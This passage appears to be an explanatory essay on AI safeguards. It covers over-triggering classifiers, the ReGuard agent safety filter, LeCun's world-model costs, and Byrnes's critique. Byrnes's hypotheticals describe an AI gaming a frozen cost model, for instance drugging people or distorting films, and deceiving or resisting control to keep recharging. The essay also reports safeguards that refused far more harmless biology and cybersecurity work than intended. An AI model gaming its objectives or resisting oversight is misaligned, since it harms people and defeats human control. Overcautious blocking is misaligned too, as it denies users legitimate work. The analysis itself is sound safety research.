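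When a classifier detected a restricted request to Fable 5, an older model answered instead. Anthropic had deliberately made the safeguards too cautious, and they took effect in just under 5% of sessions. That was much higher than the 0.05% in the earlier test, although the figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many queries. The new rules also covered far more subjects, including most of biology.

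By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology requests sent to the older model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the interventions were partly why its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

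This system still relies on human judgment. Anthropic's staff and advisers decide what counts as harmless biology, and a change to their wording can affect every new training example. Labelers would have made such decisions one answer at a time. The system also still relies on fine-tuning, because Anthropic fine-tunes the larger classifiers and had already fine-tuned the policy they guard.

### A filter that learns from outcomes

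Classifiers that read text are less useful when an agent acts in the world, because a harmless-looking action can lead to an accident several steps later. Refusing to act can also be dangerous, such as when the agent is steering a car toward an obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues present a filter called ReGuard that can replace a risky action with a safer one in *From Refusal to Recovery* (International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026).

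ReGuard starts from a number, $\ell(s)$, that measures how far a situation $s$ is from failure. In driving, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In shopping, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. A negative number means failure. The value of a situation is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

For each possible way of acting, $\pi$, the formula computes the closest the agent would come to failure, then takes the best result. If that value is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failing.

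Suppose that driving straight keeps a car five meters from the nearest obstacle for now, but leaves too little room to turn, so the margin later falls to −1. Steering now would take the car past the obstacle, coming no closer than two meters. A filter that checked only the next moment would rate going straight as safer, while ReGuard's formula gives going straight a value of −1 and steering a value of 2.

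Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model to estimate these values by reinforcement learning in a simulator. For an action $a$ that leads to situation $s'$, the target is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, this is almost the smaller of the margin just after the action and the best margin the agent can keep from then on. The small extra weight on the immediate margin helps training converge. Once trained, ReGuard allows an agent's action if the action's estimated value is positive, and otherwise substitutes its own choice.

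In the driving test below, each filter controlled the car by itself. All but the first worked from a written description of the road.

| Filter | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes, with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on the first filter's judgments of single actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgments of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
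| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Learning from outcomes worked much better than learning from an AI judge, which apparently failed to predict which actions would later cause a crash. The judge was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap. However, ReGuard flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions it couldn't recover from, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

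The shopping test was very small, with only eight carts. An agent could remove five items from a cart before checkout and had to get the total under $50. One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and only four of the 21 pairs of items that could remain would have met the budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five.

In the assistance test, ReGuard gave advice to a driver simulated by another language model. The share of safe trips rose from 45% to 64%, or from 26% to 42% when the driver listened only to urgent advice. But Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test mainly measured whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

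The same ReGuard filter worked with three different driving agents without changing their weights. But the system still depends on reinforcement learning, which set ReGuard's own weights. ReGuard acts as the policy whenever it overrides an agent, and it intervened more than 60% of the time in the assistance test.

People chose the outcomes to avoid and wrote the formulas that measure them, but nobody labeled individual actions as safe or unsafe. This works well for collisions and spending, which a simulator can measure exactly. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each filter for a single, fixed definition of failure, and that many tasks have no simulator with reliable safety signals. To report whether a message would humiliate someone, for example, a simulator would first need a way to judge humiliation.

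### LeCun's world model and built-in costs

ReGuard needed a simulator only for training. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes that an AI system should have its own simulator, called a world model, and use it to plan every action. The world model learns by predicting what will happen next, so it needs no human labels.

LeCun's slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023 explain the planning. The system forms a representation of the current situation, $s_0$, and considers a sequence of actions, $a_0$ to $a_{T-1}$. The world model $f$ predicts each new situation from the one before. Software then adjusts the actions to minimize a total cost, which can be written as

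$$G(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i R_i(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

where $G$ measures how far the final situation is from the goal and each $R_i$ is a guardrail, a cost for something the system should avoid. The guardrails apply at every step, so a plan can't get a low cost just by ending well. The system carries out the first action or two, looks at the result and plans again.

Plans can have several levels. A high-level plan for getting from New York University to Paris might be to reach the airport and catch a plane. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal of a more detailed plan, which starts with going down to the street and finding a taxi.

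Some of the costs are "intrinsic", meaning designers fix them in advance and training can't change them. A separate part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the system can evaluate a plan without simulating all its consequences. The critic needs no human labels either, because it learns from the intrinsic costs.

On one slide, LeCun applies the design to chatbots and writes that there is "No need for RLHF fine-tuning". But he doesn't rule out changing a policy's weights. On another slide, he proposes training a policy to imitate the planner's best actions, because planning is slow and the policy would let the system act quickly in familiar situations. He also keeps a small role for reinforcement learning, which would correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

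It is harder to say where the intrinsic costs come from. An engineer could code some of them in a few lines. The 2022 paper mentions low energy reserves and excessive force on a robot's body, which sensors can measure directly. It also suggests that a system should find it pleasant to perceive "joy in nearby humans" and unpleasant to perceive their pain, but no sensor measures joy. The same problem applies to factuality, toxicity and style, which the chatbot slide lists as things that guardrails could control.

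LeCun's slides list learning the costs among the "Problems to Solve". He suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from examples of behavior, and says that observed behavior should get a low cost. Nobody would have to compare answers, but if the examples showed people's behavior, the costs would still come from human choices. Someone would also have to decide whose behavior to imitate.

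### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the social costs would probably bring human labels back. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build these costs, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video recorded by a robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy and whether anyone is in pain. A model would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Designers would then freeze the model and install it as an intrinsic cost.

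Byrnes expects planning to exploit such a model. He imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them constant heroin, so that they praise it endlessly and feel no pain. Suppose the score adds the ratings for interaction, company, joy and praise, subtracts the rating for pain, and divides by five. The drugged people get 10 on each of the first four and 0 for pain, for a score of 8. A pleasant lunch might get 10 for interaction, 10 for company, 7 for joy, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a score of 5.6. Byrnes thinks some failure of this kind is likely, though he doesn't claim that an AI would necessarily choose heroin.

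The frozen model could also score things wrongly. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI finds that films of happy people get a good score, then edits the films until some odd visual texture scores better than any real person could. The planner has over-optimized the score. The critic could make similar mistakes when it predicts the cost of a plan unlike anything the system has tried. Freezing the intrinsic cost in advance prevents later training from corrupting it, but also preserves any errors it started with.

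One reader of Byrnes's post objected that the cost would receive the world model's internal representations instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the score harder to exploit, but that people would struggle to label representations they can't read. The representations would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost had to stay fixed. Another reader suggested starting from a model that had already learned to predict video, which would then need only a modest number of labels. Byrnes had already assumed something like this, and it would still require some human labels.

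A designer could avoid human labels by using RAIN's approach and asking a pretrained model whether the people in a scene are in pain. This weakens Byrnes's objection if it is read as a claim that human labels are unavoidable. The objection is stronger as a warning about exploitation, because a planner can search for an AI judge's mistakes just as it can for those of a model trained on ratings. A guided decoder produced nonsense when it followed only a cost model, which suggests that the warning also applies to present systems, though on a much smaller scale than Byrnes has in mind.

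Byrnes also criticizes hand-written costs. A term that penalizes a low battery needs no labels and is easy to measure. But he argues that it would give a capable AI a reason to make sure nobody could stop it from recharging, which might include deceiving people or resisting their control. Someone would have to anticipate this and write another term to prevent it.

### LeCun's answers

In his 2023 slides, LeCun comes closest to a reply when he briefly answers the question of how to solve the alignment problem. He recommends "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems", meaning systems cut off from the outside world. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for powerful entities, which he calls "law making".

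Testing would catch some bad cost functions, but people would still have to judge the system's behavior, as with the guardrails in LeCun's 2024 interview. The comparison with law partly undermines his argument. Companies look for loopholes in laws, and legislatures and courts work hard to close them. A fixed cost function has no judge to decide that a plan satisfies the function but defeats its purpose.

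LeCun was still promoting world models in 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. His company, AMI Labs, had recently raised more than $1 billion to develop the approach.

Better predictions would prevent accidents that happen because a system doesn't foresee the consequences of an action, but they wouldn't help with consequences that the costs fail to penalize. In Byrnes's heroin example, the AI correctly predicts the patients' praise, and a more accurate world model would only make the plan more likely to work.
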